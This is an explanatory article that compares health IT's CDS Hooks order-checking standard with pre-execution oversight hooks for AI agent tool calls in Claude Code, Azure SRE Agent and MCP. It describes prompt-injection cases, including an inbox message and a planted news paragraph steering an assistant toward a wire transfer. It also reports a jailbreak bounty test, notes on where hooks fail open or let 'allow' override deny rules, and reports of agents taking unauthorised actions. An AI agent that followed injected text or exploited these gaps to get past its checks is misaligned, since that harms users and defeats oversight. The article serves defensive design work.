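# What interoperable oversight protocols for AI agent actions can learn from health IT standards

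## What is an oversight interface for agent actions, and why compare it with health IT?

An oversight interface for agent actions is an agreed way for one program to show another what an AI agent is about to do, and to get an answer before the agent does it. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling other software, often with nobody approving each step. Several companies now publish oversight interfaces, but most are incompatible with one another. Health care has had a shared interface for about a decade, though for human actions rather than agent actions. It lets outside software check a clinician's order before the clinician signs it.

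A clinician has entered an order for a liquid antibiotic, amoxicillin with clavulanate, 5 mL twice a day for ten days, and is about to press "sign". The order is complete, but the pharmacy has not received it. HL7, the main standards body for health data, uses this prescription as sample data on its *Order Sign* page. Before the clinician signs, the record system can send the draft to a separate service, which may find something she missed, such as an old note of a penicillin allergy. The published version of the page, HL7's *order-sign*, places this check among the last events before an order stops being a draft.

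In the worked example for one of Microsoft's own specifications, an office agent reads an email thread, writes a reply and requests to run a function called "send_email", with an address in the "to" field. Company policy forbids the agent to write to outsiders. Before any mail is sent, the program that runs the agent passes the function's name and the address to separate policy software, which returns "deny", so the program never sends the message. Payments work the same way. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes an agent whose credential allows charges of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. A request for a larger charge is refused before any money moves.

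### The parts and their names

Both cases involve a pending action, which is fully specified but has not happened yet. The host system is the software that holds the pending action and can carry it out. The checker is separate software that receives the pending action and returns advice or a decision. The hook is the point in the workflow where the host system calls the checker. A verdict is a decision from the checker in a form that software can apply directly (allow, warn, deny, or escalate to a person).

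| | Hospital order | Agent's email or payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pending action | Prescription without a signature | Request that has not run |
| Host system | Medical record system | Runtime around the agent |
| Hook | Clinician is ready to sign | Model has requested a tool |
| Checker | Decision support service | Policy software |
| Usual answer | Advice for the clinician to read | Verdict for the runtime to apply |

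"Agent" has a less settled meaning than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, says there is no agreed definition and defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds that an agent, unlike a chatbot, works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, observing the result and adjusting, until the task is done or it needs a person.

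The actions in that loop are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with particular arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. The model only produces the request. Separate software, called the runtime, executes it, and an outside check depends on this separation. As Uchibeke points out, a check in the runtime still applies when somebody has tricked the model into making a bad request.

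On the medical side, the host is an electronic health record, or EHR. The eCQI Resource Center's *Electronic health record (EHR)*, a US government glossary entry, defines it as a digital record of a patient's health information over time, including medications, allergies, laboratory results and diagnoses. People also use the term for the software, which is where clinicians place their orders. Clinical decision support, or CDS, is software that advises clinicians about a particular patient while they work. *Clinical Decision Support*, from AHRQ, the US agency that funds research on the quality of care, says CDS includes alerts about dangerous situations, reminders for preventive care and ready-made sets of orders for a given condition.

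EHR vendors build much of this support into their own products, but a standard becomes necessary when the support comes from somebody else. HL7 (Health Level Seven) is a non-profit body that has written standards for exchanging health data since 1987. Its FHIR standard (pronounced "fire") defines how to represent a patient, an allergy or a prescription as data and how to fetch it over the web. The antibiotic order above, for instance, is a FHIR record of the type "MedicationRequest" with the status "draft". A companion standard called CDS Hooks covers sending such records to a checker at the right moment.

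### What "interoperable" adds

Both checks can be built without a standard. A hospital can pay its EHR vendor to connect one service, and a company can write a rule about outside recipients into one agent. But if every pair needs its own connection, six host systems and five checkers need thirty. With an interoperable interface, each of the eleven implements it once, and then one checker can serve many vendors' hosts and one host can use many checkers.

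Medicine has working examples of the first. *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* describes a service that alerts emergency and urgent care clinicians when a patient's gonorrhea treatment is missing or wrong, or when the patient also needs an HIV test. The company Elimu Informatics hosted it in the cloud, so the treatment rules were kept in one place and a guideline update needed only one edit. Two large health systems, Yale New Haven Health and Mass General Brigham, piloted it in 2024. The project team writes of "the EHR at our study sites" in the singular, so the pilot is better evidence that one checker can serve different organisations than that it can work with different vendors' products. Only a few EHR products supported the standard at the time, all of them partially, and the gaps at the pilot sites affected the design.

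The second benefit is that one host can use many checkers, which matters because no single checker covers everything. One service may compare a new drug with the patient's genes and another may look for a missing test, and the same signature can trigger both. HL7's current specification, *CDS Hooks*, supports this and requires the EHR to give each service only the data it requested.

Agents in 2026 are mostly still at the stage of thirty connections. Microsoft complains that each agent framework, the toolkit that developers build agents with, has its own extension points, so a company has to rewrite the same policy for every framework it uses. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, find similar duplication among individual teams, with every team that deploys an agent building its own audit format, policy dialect and route for escalating problems to a person. They blame a failure of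 coordination, because they think the pieces already exist in communities that were never set up to combine them. They base this on reading well-known frameworks and policy tools, and leave a structured survey to a later paper, but Microsoft, which can draw on its customers' experience, reports much the same pattern.

### Who wants a shared interface

Buyers that run agents from several vendors want to write each rule once, and their security teams want one place to set rules and audit what happened. Makers of checkers want access to every host without a separate engineering project for each, and they are among the loudest advocates of a common interface. Uchibeke, for example, works for APort Technologies, which makes a checker and has published an open specification for others to adopt. On payments, the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026)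 argues that agents already complete purchases for people and that sellers need a common way to confirm that a person authorised them. Its author, Andrew Shikiar, runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards.

Governments have started to take an interest, though their work does not yet deal directly with the checker. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched a programme on agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption", but is mainly about agents that cannot work with each other or with outside data. A bill in the House of Representatives comes closer. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported in September that two members had introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act after a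 run of incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions. The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for verifying what agents do and for keeping tamper-proof logs. Most organisations could ignore the standards, but federal contractors would come under pressure to meet them. Security companies including Palo Alto Networks support the bill, though other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

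### Why health care is a useful precedent

Many industries check actions before they happen, as banks do when they screen payments. Health care is an unusually close comparison because its checks, like the ones agent builders want, concern a single action, happen before it takes effect, and can come from a company that did not make the host.

The circumstances are also fairly similar. Competing vendors sell EHRs, and they had no obvious reason to open their products to outside checkers, including each other's. A wrong dose can kill, and bad warnings waste the time of busy clinicians. Decision support in health IT has a long public research record. AHRQ (2024) marked the twentieth year of its digital health research programme and noted that decision support had been a constant focus. No comparable record exists for agents, some of whose interfaces are only months old.

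The two fields have also begun to overlap. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a page on the US government's site for health data standards, now covers both HL7's standards and the Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic created for connecting AI models to data and tools. HL7's draft guide *Using FHIR Clinical Reasoning with CDS Hooks* lists AI integrations among the example scenarios still to be written. *ClinGuard* (2026) combines the two cases from the start of this section. It is an outside layer that works on FHIR data and evaluates each change a clinical AI agent proposes before the change takes effect. This proof of concept uses a research database and has not run in live care.

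### Three limits of the comparison

In health care, a licensed person normally makes the final decision. HL7 has the checker return its advice in "cards", which the EHR may display and whose suggestions the user may accept or reject. A mediocre checker can be acceptable in that setting because a trained reader who has met the patient filters its advice. Agents often have no such reader. Anthropic looked at 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop "in some way". That figure is generous because it counts quite loose kinds of involvement, and rough because Claude classified the calls and could see only part of each customer's system. Among users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, newcomers let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If no person reads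 the checker's advice, either the runtime has to enforce it as a rule or the agent has to read it, which is different from a doctor reading it.

The word "normally" allows for an exception in Utah, the first state to let a chatbot handle prescription renewals with no physician involved. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the pilot halted. Utah had to waive its rules to allow the pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to step in.

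Orders also come far more slowly than tool calls. A clinician takes time to think about and enter each order, so a short wait for a checker is barely noticeable. HL7 asks services to answer in about half a second. At that speed, an agent that makes 200 tool calls in one task would lose 100 seconds to checks. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for his checker, which would cut the delay to about 11 seconds. Software can therefore keep pace more easily than human supervisors can. Anthropic observes that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. Checking only the calls that matter may help, since just 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

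The last and probably deepest difference is that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, a known attack in which somebody plants instructions in material the agent will process, and the agent follows them. In Anthropic's example, one message in an inbox tells the agent to forward the last ten emails to a stranger. A wrong laboratory value can mislead a clinician, but a sentence hidden in a referral letter cannot control what she prescribes.

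Kumar and Jha describe a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm summarises news for client briefings. The assistant can only draft emails. An attacker publishes a news item that looks accurate but contains a paragraph telling AI assistants to recommend an immediate wire transfer to a certain account. The assistant includes the recommendation in its draft. The manager, who has trusted the tool for four months, makes small edits and sends the email, and the funds clear before the compliance staff notice. A human was in the loop throughout, but Kumar and Jha argue that the firm lacked a rule, enforceable by software, that text from the news feed may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations to act.

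A checker can apply that rule only if the host reports where the recommendation came from, and the medical interface has no field for this. The context that HL7 defines for the signing hook contains only the user, the patient, the visit and the draft orders. Nothing in it records what led the user to write the order, because the interface was designed to catch mistakes by clinicians who are assumed to act in good faith. A checker for agents has to allow for the possibility that an attacker effectively wrote the pending action.

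In a test with a $5,000 bounty, Uchibeke found that attackers talked the model into breaking its rules 74.6% of the time when the checker's policy was permissive. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. This was a vendor's test of its own product, and a restrictive policy may also block work that the user wanted. The checker applied fixed rules. A checker that uses a language model to judge each action has to read some of the attacker's text, so the same tricks may work on it.

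## How does a medical record system send a pending order to an outside checker?

The EHR sends the order as a web request when the clinician is about to sign, and the checker returns its advice in the reply. The CDS Hooks standard specifies the address, the fields and the format of both messages. It leaves much of the rest to the EHR, including whether anyone sees the advice.

For example, a patient who has used warfarin, a blood thinner, for years gets a urinary infection, and the clinician picks trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that slows the body's breakdown of warfarin. The patient's blood may clot too slowly, which can cause serious bleeding. Clinicians monitor this risk with the INR, a blood test whose result rises as clotting slows. HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, a guide to checking for drug interactions with CDS Hooks, works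 through the similar case of warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers.

The sample messages below are in JSON, the plain-text data format that CDS Hooks uses. They are short examples made up for this patient, and real messages would also identify each drug by a code. They follow version 2.0.1, which made no substantive changes to version 2.0, according to HL7's *Change Log*. Laakso (2022) announced version 2.0 for HL7 that September in *STU Publication of HL7 Cross Paradigm Specification*. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026), a build report from 24 November, shows version 3.0.0 in preparation and the second trial-use edition still current.

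### Discovery

Long before anyone writes the prescription, the EHR gets a list of the checker's services by sending a request to the checker's base address followed by "/cds-services".

```json
{
  "services": [{
    "hook": "order-sign",
    "id": "warfarin-check",
    "title": "Warfarin interaction check",
    "description": "Warns if a new order may interact with warfarin",
    "prefetch": {
      "patient": "Patient/{{context.patientId}}",
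      "meds": "MedicationRequest?patient={{context.patientId}}&status=active",
      "inr": "Observation?patient={{context.patientId}}&code=6301-6&_sort=-date&_count=1"
    }
  }]
}
```

This checker offers one service, for the order-sign hook. The "id" is the last part of the address where the EHR will send orders, which here ends in "/cds-services/warfarin-check". The three lines under "prefetch" are prefetch templates, FHIR queries for the EHR to run in advance. They retrieve the patient's basic details, active prescriptions and latest INR. When it calls the service, the EHR replaces the part in double braces with the patient's identifier.

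The checker's developer has to write these queries before any order exists. HL7 lets the placeholders use only simple top-level fields of the request, such as the patient's identifier, and not the draft orders. A template therefore cannot select laboratory results according to the drug being ordered. The warfarin service has to request the INR with every order, even an order for a special diet, or fetch it separately after receiving the drug order.

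The checker may also need more than a list of prescriptions. In HL7's drug-interaction guide, the sample service requests four kinds of medication record (prescriptions, doses given, drugs dispensed and statements about what the patient takes) as well as the patient's diagnoses. A patient may well be taking warfarin prescribed by another hospital, which the local list of orders would not show.

### The request

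The clinician enters the antibiotic and presses "sign". The EHR now sends this to the checker:

```json
{
  "hook": "order-sign",
  "hookInstance": "7c1f0c52-3b1e-4f0e-9d55-2a8c6f1b9e04",
  "fhirServer": "https://ehr.example.org/fhir",
  "fhirAuthorization": {
    "access_token": "opaque-token",
    "token_type": "Bearer",
    "expires_in": 30,
    "scope": "patient/Observation.read",
    "patient": "4471",
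    "subject": "warfarin-checker"
  },
  "context": {
    "userId": "Practitioner/example",
    "patientId": "4471",
    "draftOrders": {
      "resourceType": "Bundle",
      "type": "collection",
      "entry": [{ "resource": {
        "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
        "id": "tmp-smx-1",
        "status": "draft",
        "intent": "order",
        "medicationCodeableConcept": {
          "text": "Trimethoprim 160 mg / sulfamethoxazole 800 mg tablet" },
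        "subject": { "reference": "Patient/4471" },
        "dosageInstruction": [{ "text": "1 tablet twice a day" }]
      }}]
    }
  },
  "prefetch": {
    "patient": { "resourceType": "Patient", "id": "4471", "...": "..." },
    "meds": {
      "resourceType": "Bundle",
      "type": "searchset",
      "entry": [{ "resource": {
        "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
        "status": "active",
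        "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "Warfarin 5 mg tablet" },
        "...": "..."
      }}]
    }
  }
}
```

The "hook" field names the point in the workflow. "hookInstance" identifies this particular call, so two prescriptions written one after the other get different values. "context" holds the data that the hook's definition prescribes. For the order-sign hook, the pending order is in "draftOrders".

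That field covers every unsigned order from the current session. In HL7's sample data, an order for a puréed diet is in the same bundle as the antibiotic order. If a clinician started warfarin and the antibiotic together, neither drug would be on the patient's active list yet, but the checker could still detect the interaction. The hook can also fire when a clinician revises an order and signs it again. HL7 rates order-sign at 5 on a maturity scale from 0 to 6. That level requires production use in at least two EHRs and three independent services.

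An order that is ready to sign contains the dose, quantity and route, which a careful checker needs, but by then the clinician has already made up her mind. HL7's drug-interaction guide therefore recommends that services also use an earlier hook, order-select, which fires when she picks the drug, on the theory that advice is less of a burden while she is still deciding. The same warning may then appear twice. The guide lets the service hold back the repeat only if the EHR requests it. In a teaching hospital, a junior doctor may select the drug and a senior doctor sign the order, so the repeat would be the first warning the senior doctor sees.

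### Two routes to the patient's data

The request above contains the medication list but not the INR, although the checker's prefetch queries cover both. HL7 allows an EHR to satisfy all, some or none of these queries. The drug-interaction guide advises against satisfying only some, but the core standard has no such restriction.

The EHR sends the key with an empty result if it runs a query and finds nothing, but leaves the key out if it does not or cannot run the query. A checker that treated a missing "meds" key as an empty medication list would not flag the antibiotic for a patient on warfarin.

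The checker can query the EHR's own FHIR server for any missing data, using the access token in "fhirAuthorization". The EHR creates this token before the call and sends it with the request, so the checker can skip the usual exchange of messages to obtain one. In the example, the token lets the checker read only test results for patient 4471. The token should also expire quickly. The sample token in the core specification lasts 300 seconds, and HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to Coverage Requirements Discovery (CRD), which lets EHRs ask insurers what they require for an order, recommends no more than 30 seconds. HL7 also advises the EHR to cancel the token once the call is over.

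Both routes exist because of speed. HL7 sets a target of half a second for a reply, and each query the checker makes with the token uses up part of that time. Prefetching is quicker because the EHR may already have the data in memory, but it means sending data that most orders do not need. Using the token is slower, but less of the patient's record leaves the hospital.

Suppose the EHR had also left out the medication list and supplied no token. The checker could not determine whether the patient takes warfarin, and a reply with no warnings would look like a clean result. In that case HL7 requires the checker to return error 412, "Precondition Failed", which means that it lacked the data to run the check. The service's developer decides which data are essential. This checker could reasonably run without an INR, but not without the medication list.

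The core standard limits the checker to the user's own access rights, so it may not see more than the clinician can. In an example from HL7's drug-interaction guide, a patient who is about to start warfarin also takes an antidepressant of a type that can add to the risk of bleeding, and has agreed to share that fact only with the mental health provider who prescribed it. The clinician ordering warfarin cannot see the antidepressant, so the checker cannot either, and nobody gets a warning. The guide discusses an exception in which the hospital would give the checker wider access, and the checker would then suggest asking the patient about other medicines. It recommends this only where the hospital has a special procedure for overriding privacy. But the exception is still hard to reconcile with the core standard, which makes no allowance for such a procedure.

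### The reply

The checker finds warfarin in the medication list, fetches the INR with its token, and answers:

```json
{
  "cards": [{
    "uuid": "2f6c1b7a-90de-4c55-8a3e-5d1f7b20c9aa",
    "summary": "This antibiotic with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding",
    "indicator": "critical",
    "detail": "Latest INR: 2.8. Expect it to rise within days.",
    "source": { "label": "Example Interaction Service" },
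    "selectionBehavior": "at-most-one",
    "suggestions": [{
      "uuid": "b81e44d0-6a0f-4f0b-b6a7-0f2f9c3f1d11",
      "label": "Replace with nitrofurantoin",
      "actions": [
        { "type": "delete",
          "description": "Remove the draft antibiotic order",
          "resourceId": "MedicationRequest/tmp-smx-1" },
        { "type": "create",
          "description": "Order nitrofurantoin",
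          "resource": { "resourceType": "MedicationRequest", "...": "..." } }
      ]
    }],
    "overrideReasons": [{
      "code": "will-monitor",
      "system": "https://checker.example.com/reasons",
      "display": "Will monitor INR closely"
    }],
    "links": [{
      "label": "Open warfarin dosing app",
      "url": "https://checker.example.com/launch",
      "type": "smart"
    }]
  }],
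  "systemActions": [{
    "type": "update",
    "description": "Record on the order that the check ran",
    "resource": { "resourceType": "MedicationRequest", "id": "tmp-smx-1", "...": "..." }
  }]
}
```

Each card needs a summary of under 140 characters, a source and an urgency level. Everything else in it is optional.

Advice has one of three urgency levels: "info", "warning" or "critical". Until 2018 the draft standard used "hard-stop" instead of "critical". *docs / Issue #340 May 2018 Ballot Comment 134* (cds-hooks-bot, 2018), an automated copy of a comment on the draft, records an objection from the University of Utah that the list confused the urgency of the advice with what should happen on the screen. The commenter proposed low, medium and high, and wanted each EHR to decide how to show them. The working group voted 25 to 0 to rename "hard-stop" and kept the other two.

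On a vocabulary page in FHIR version 4.0.1, HL7 used the new word, "critical", but kept the old meaning, defining a critical response as one that "indicates the workflow should not be allowed to proceed". HL7 (2023) later introduced a milder definition, in which critical information is highly urgent and somebody should address it immediately. Two EHR developers reading different official definitions of the same word could therefore have built different responses, one a block and the other a red banner.

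The levels also have no common scale. One sample card in the drug-interaction guide labels naproxen with warfarin as critical. In another sample, for a different painkiller, the interaction is labelled only a warning, while a card about the patient not taking a stomach-protecting drug is labelled critical. The standard lets an EHR sort cards by urgency, but the resulting order depends on how each service rates its own cards.

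Suggestions let the clinician act on the advice with a click. The EHR applies all the actions in a suggestion together, so choosing nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that interferes much less with warfarin, removes the old draft and creates the new order. The "selectionBehavior" field specifies how many suggestions the clinician may choose, and HL7 requires it on any card with suggestions. HL7's drug-interaction samples leave it out, so a developer who copies them would produce cards that a strict EHR could reject.

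If the clinician dismisses the card to keep the original order, the EHR should offer her the override reasons, and it may add others. Because there is no standard list of reasons, a hospital with five checkers may collect five different codes for "I know, and I will monitor it", which makes the answers hard to compare.

A link opens either an ordinary web page or a SMART app, a program that runs inside the EHR under a companion standard. A service may mark a link for immediate launch, which lets the EHR open the app without showing the card. The app must then convey the card's advice.

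The "systemActions" field of the reply lists changes that the EHR may apply without showing them to anyone. In the example, the action adds a note to the order recording that the check ran. HL7 added the feature in version 2.0. Under its *Da Vinci* guide, insurers return their coverage information this way, so it goes into the order without a pop-up.

### No verdict

The reply has no field for "allow" or "deny". A service with nothing to tell the clinician returns an empty list of cards, whether it compared the antibiotic with every drug the patient takes and found no problem or has no rule about antibiotics at all. Clinicians and EHRs would therefore be wrong to treat an empty list as approval.

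A checker can come closest to refusing an order by returning a system action of type "delete" for the draft order. The format permits this because system actions follow the same pattern as the actions in a suggestion. But the EHR decides whether to apply the deletion, and if it does, the clinician might find the order gone with no explanation. An early draft of CDS Hooks had a "decisions" field, but it carried the user's own choices rather than the checker's. For example, a clinician might pick a blood pressure drug in a separate app, and the service would pass her choice back so that the prescription was waiting when she returned.

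An EHR can still block an order by refusing to complete the signature until the clinician has dealt with the critical card, and some EHRs could be configured to do this. But the EHR controls that block, and the checker has no standard way to request it or find out that it occurred. A clinician can tell from a card's text how serious the problem is, but an agent's runtime would have to rely on only the urgency level and the proposed changes.

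### What the checker learns afterwards

The EHR can report back to a feedback address, which is the service's address followed by "/feedback". If the clinician keeps the antibiotic and gives her reason, the message looks like this:

```json
{
  "feedback": [{
    "card": "2f6c1b7a-90de-4c55-8a3e-5d1f7b20c9aa",
    "outcome": "overridden",
    "overrideReason": {
      "reason": { "code": "will-monitor",
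                  "system": "https://checker.example.com/reasons" },
      "userComment": "INR booked for Thursday"
    },
    "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-12-03T10:05:31Z"
  }]
}
```

A card's outcome is either "accepted" or "overridden". For an accepted card, the message also lists the suggestions the clinician chose. If she dismisses the card without giving a reason, the EHR can report the override without one.

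If a clinician does not interact with the card, HL7 counts it as ignored and the EHR sends nothing, partly because she may still act on it later. This makes it hard for the checker's maker to tell how often clinicians accept its cards. If the service returns 100 cards in a week and receives reports of 15 accepted and 25 overridden, the other 60 could be cards that clinicians ignored, cards that the EHR never displayed, or cards from a hospital that does not send feedback, since HL7 only recommends that EHRs be capable of it. An acceptance rate calculated from the 40 reports would be 37.5%, but the true rate might be as low as 15%. Repeated reports about the same card, which HL7 also allows, could distort the count further.

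The message doesn't record what happened to the patient, or whether the clinician changed the order by hand after reading the card and closing it. HL7 removed an earlier version of this channel from the standard before 1.0, pending more experience with it, and restored it in 2.0.

### Trust between the two sides

CDS Hooks relies mostly on contracts to establish trust. Before the first call, the hospital and its EHR vendor are supposed to investigate the checker's maker, and HL7 recommends that they keep a list of the services they have vetted and the links that are safe to show. The parties then negotiate a service agreement that settles which data the checker gets, which hooks trigger it and how it must protect that data. All of this happens outside the protocol, and HL7 also does not specify how the EHR registers a new checker with the system that issues access tokens. An EHR can find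 a warfarin service through discovery, but people still have to decide whether to use it.

The technical part is mainly about identity. The encrypted web connection proves to the EHR that it has reached the right checker. To prove its own identity, the EHR attaches a signed token to its requests, separate from the one that gives access to data. This token contains the name of the EHR that issued it, the exact address it is meant for, and its expiry time. It also contains a one-time code that stops an eavesdropper from reusing it, and an optional field that identifies the hospital. The EHR signs the token with a private key that it never shares, and the checker verifies the signature with the matching public key. HL7 bans both unsigned tokens and signatures made with a shared secret. It recommends that the checker accept only issuers on a list the checker maintains.

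The token's signature establishes who called but does not cover the order, because none of the token's fields contain or summarise the request. The reply is unsigned. Encryption protects both messages in transit, but if the hospital and the checker's maker later disagreed about whether the warfarin warning was sent, each would have only its own logs. Someone who needs to show later that a checker approved one exact payment by an agent would want stronger evidence.

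HL7's list of risks includes a checker that returns dangerous suggestions or links to dangerous apps. The defences are again vetting the checker and having a clinician read the card. System actions bypass the clinician, so an EHR that applies them automatically relies on vetting alone.

### What the standard leaves to the host

| Choice for the EHR | Rule in CDS Hooks 2.0.1 |
|---|---|
| Whether to call the checker | It may add its own conditions, by user, workflow or service |
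| Whether to display a card | It may |
| Whether to apply a system action | It decides |
| How to reconcile several services | None |
| What to do if no reply comes | None |

EHR makers use this freedom. athenahealth's *athenaOne CDS Hooks Integration Guide*, for developers connecting a checker to its EHR, lists order-select as the only supported hook, so the warfarin check in this example, which runs only at order-sign, would never run there. The guide also has sections on creating and deleting orders from a suggestion, but none on updating them. By contrast, HL7's guide for insurers requires EHRs to support order-sign for the types of order they handle, so a product's support may depend on which HL7 documents its maker set out to follow. HL7's draft *Change Log* for version 3.0.0 lists an addition explaining how a checker's developer can find out what a particular EHR supports, and another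 recommending that EHR makers describe this in plain language.

Checkers that answer the same signature may disagree. Suppose a second service, which promotes the right choice of antibiotics, returns a card favouring trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole because laboratory tests show it will work against this infection. Both cards are correct, but the clinician gets contradictory advice. Neither service can adjust, since the request doesn't include what other checkers returned. HL7 acknowledges the problem and invites both sides to "consider the implications", but sets no rule for which card comes first or what to do if two system actions change the same order.

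The standard leaves error handling nearly as open. At a testing event in Madrid in 2017, about a dozen people from EHR vendors, checker makers and a health care organisation agreed that services should use the web's ordinary status codes and choose what to put in the body of an error message, and that each EHR should log the problem. *docs / Issue #14 How should a cds-service let an EHR know* (kpshek and grahamegrieve, 2017) records a disagreement over whether that was enough. After kpshek reported the agreement, grahamegrieve replied that an EHR would not know what it would receive or how to show the user a coherent message, and asked for a short list of permitted formats. Another participant raised the case of a service in which some rules run and others fail. Version 2.0.1 gives error 412 a definite meaning and otherwise stays close to the Madrid agreement. It has no standard field for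 reporting that a check was only partly completed.

The checker has a target of answering within half a second, but HL7 does not say how long the EHR should wait or whether the clinician may sign the order in the meantime. In the insurers' guide, however, HL7 requires the insurer's service to answer within 5 seconds in 90% of calls. The limit rises to 10 seconds for booking an appointment. It is also 10 seconds for signing an order if the EHR has not called about that patient in the past day, because the insurer has then had no chance to collect data in advance. After the limit passes, the EHR may abandon the call or let the answer arrive in the background, and it must give the clinician a way to continue without the answer.

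Ten times the core target is a long wait at a busy clinic, and one call in ten may take even longer without breaking the rule. HL7 accepts incomplete answers here because later stages of the payment process can catch what the first check missed. The warfarin patient has less protection from later checks. A pharmacist may notice the interaction, but if nobody does, a warning that arrives after the first few tablets may be too late.

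## How are AI agents' pending actions checked today?

An agent's runtime usually pauses before a tool call and runs a check that the customer has supplied, in a format specific to that product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to reach their tools, recommends that a person be able to refuse a call, but it has no finished method for consulting an outside checker. Microsoft and several independent developers proposed shared interfaces in 2026. Most of these proposals come from a single company or author.

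### Hooks in individual products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's computer. Suppose it is about to run "rm -rf /tmp/build", which deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. Claude Code first triggers an event called PreToolUse and sends the customer's hook the tool's name, the full command and an identifier for the call. The hook can be a short script, a web service or a second language model that judges the command. In an example from Anthropic, a script finds "rm -rf" in the text and returns "deny". Claude Code then blocks the command and shows the model the reason, and the model can try another approach.

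A hook can also return "allow", ask the user to decide, or rewrite the command. If it returns nothing, Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules rather than treating the command as approved. Clinicians likewise must not treat an empty list of cards in CDS Hooks as approval.

By default, if a hook's script crashes, or its web service is down or too slow, Claude Code continues as if the hook had not blocked the action. A mistyped script path therefore disables the check, and the main sign is an error notice in the transcript. For scripts and web services, customers can reverse this default by setting "onFailure" to "block". Most programs signal failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code treats only exit code 2 from a hook script as a refusal.

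Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, has a similar arrangement. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes an event also called PreToolUse, and the two products share several field names and the use of exit code 2. Microsoft's message adds some facts useful to a checker, such as whether the tool writes data and whether the agent is running autonomously. Here too, a hook that fails lets the call through unless the customer has chosen otherwise.

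The same answer can have very different effects in different products. In Azure SRE Agent, "allow" overrides the customer's access policies, including a rule that denies the tool everywhere. Microsoft logs each override and advises customers to let only trusted administrators write hooks. In Claude Code, "allow" cannot override a deny rule, according to *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a guide on a developer's personal website. A checker that returned "allow" to mean "no objection" would cause trouble in both products. In Claude Code, it would approve a call that the user might otherwise have had to confirm. In Azure SRE Agent, it would also override the deny rules.

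The products also differ in how they handle multiple hooks. Claude Code runs all the matching hooks at once, while Azure SRE Agent runs them in order and stops at the first "deny" or "ask". If an early hook returns "ask", the later ones never run, so the user may approve a call that a later hook would have denied.

Other products have their own names for roughly the same moment. Uchibeke, whose company maintains adapters for several of them, lists "beforeShellExecution" in the code editor Cursor and, among toolkits for building agents, "on_tool_start" in LangChain and "@before_tool_call" in CrewAI. Google's toolkit has "before_tool_callback", and OpenAI's has "guardrails", which Microsoft describes as checks on an agent's input and output. Judging by its name, the Cursor hook runs only before shell commands, so an adapter that relied on it alone would miss calls to other tools.

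### What the Model Context Protocol leaves open

MCP specifies how an application lists and calls a server's tools. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though many of those probably come from automated builds. The version dated 28 July 2026 was still the latest in September, when Granados (2026) wrote about it for the Agentic AI Foundation in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*.

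Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that applications show the user a tool's arguments before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. These are all "should" rules, which developers may set aside if they have a reason. The protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user, so an application that never asks for approval can still use it.

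A server can also label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive. Labels from a trusted server can help a checker decide which calls need attention. A malicious server could label a deletion tool as read-only, so Model Context Protocol requires applications to distrust the labels unless they trust the server.

The July version lets a server respond to a call with a question. The application puts the question to the user, then repeats the call with the answer attached. A manager at Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to ask users to confirm the price of a new project before creating it, or a query that would delete data. This is useful, but it leaves the check to the tool's maker, and the maker of an email tool has no way to know that one customer forbids messages to outsiders.

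The same version puts the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. A gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, can then accept or reject a call without reading the body. The name alone shows that the agent is sending an email, but not to whom. A server can also specify arguments to copy into headers, but Model Context Protocol advises against this for personal information, which usually includes email addresses. A gateway would therefore have to read the message body to enforce the rule about outsiders.

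Microsoft complained in April that MCP has no built-in point where software checks a call against policy before it runs. The programme of MCP Dev Summit North America (2026), held the same month, described the result as "a fragmented landscape of bespoke sidecars and proxies". A session there covered a proposed remedy called interceptors, which are checkers that an application can find and call through MCP itself. *Implement Go interceptor chain* (Degiorgio, 2026) describes the design, in which the application requests a list of interceptors with "interceptors/list" and runs one with "interceptor/invoke". This is quite close to CDS Hooks, where the EHR fetches a list of services and then calls them by name.

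Interceptors are unfinished. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005*, a design note for a product that already works as an interceptor, reports that a working group received its charter on 21 April 2026 and that a refined proposal replaced the November 2025 original the next day. Model Context Protocol listed the proposal as a draft in July, with the code in an experimental repository. Even a finished version might not unify the products described above, because Model Context Protocol excludes applications' own hook engines, such as Claude Code's, from the group's work.

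### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

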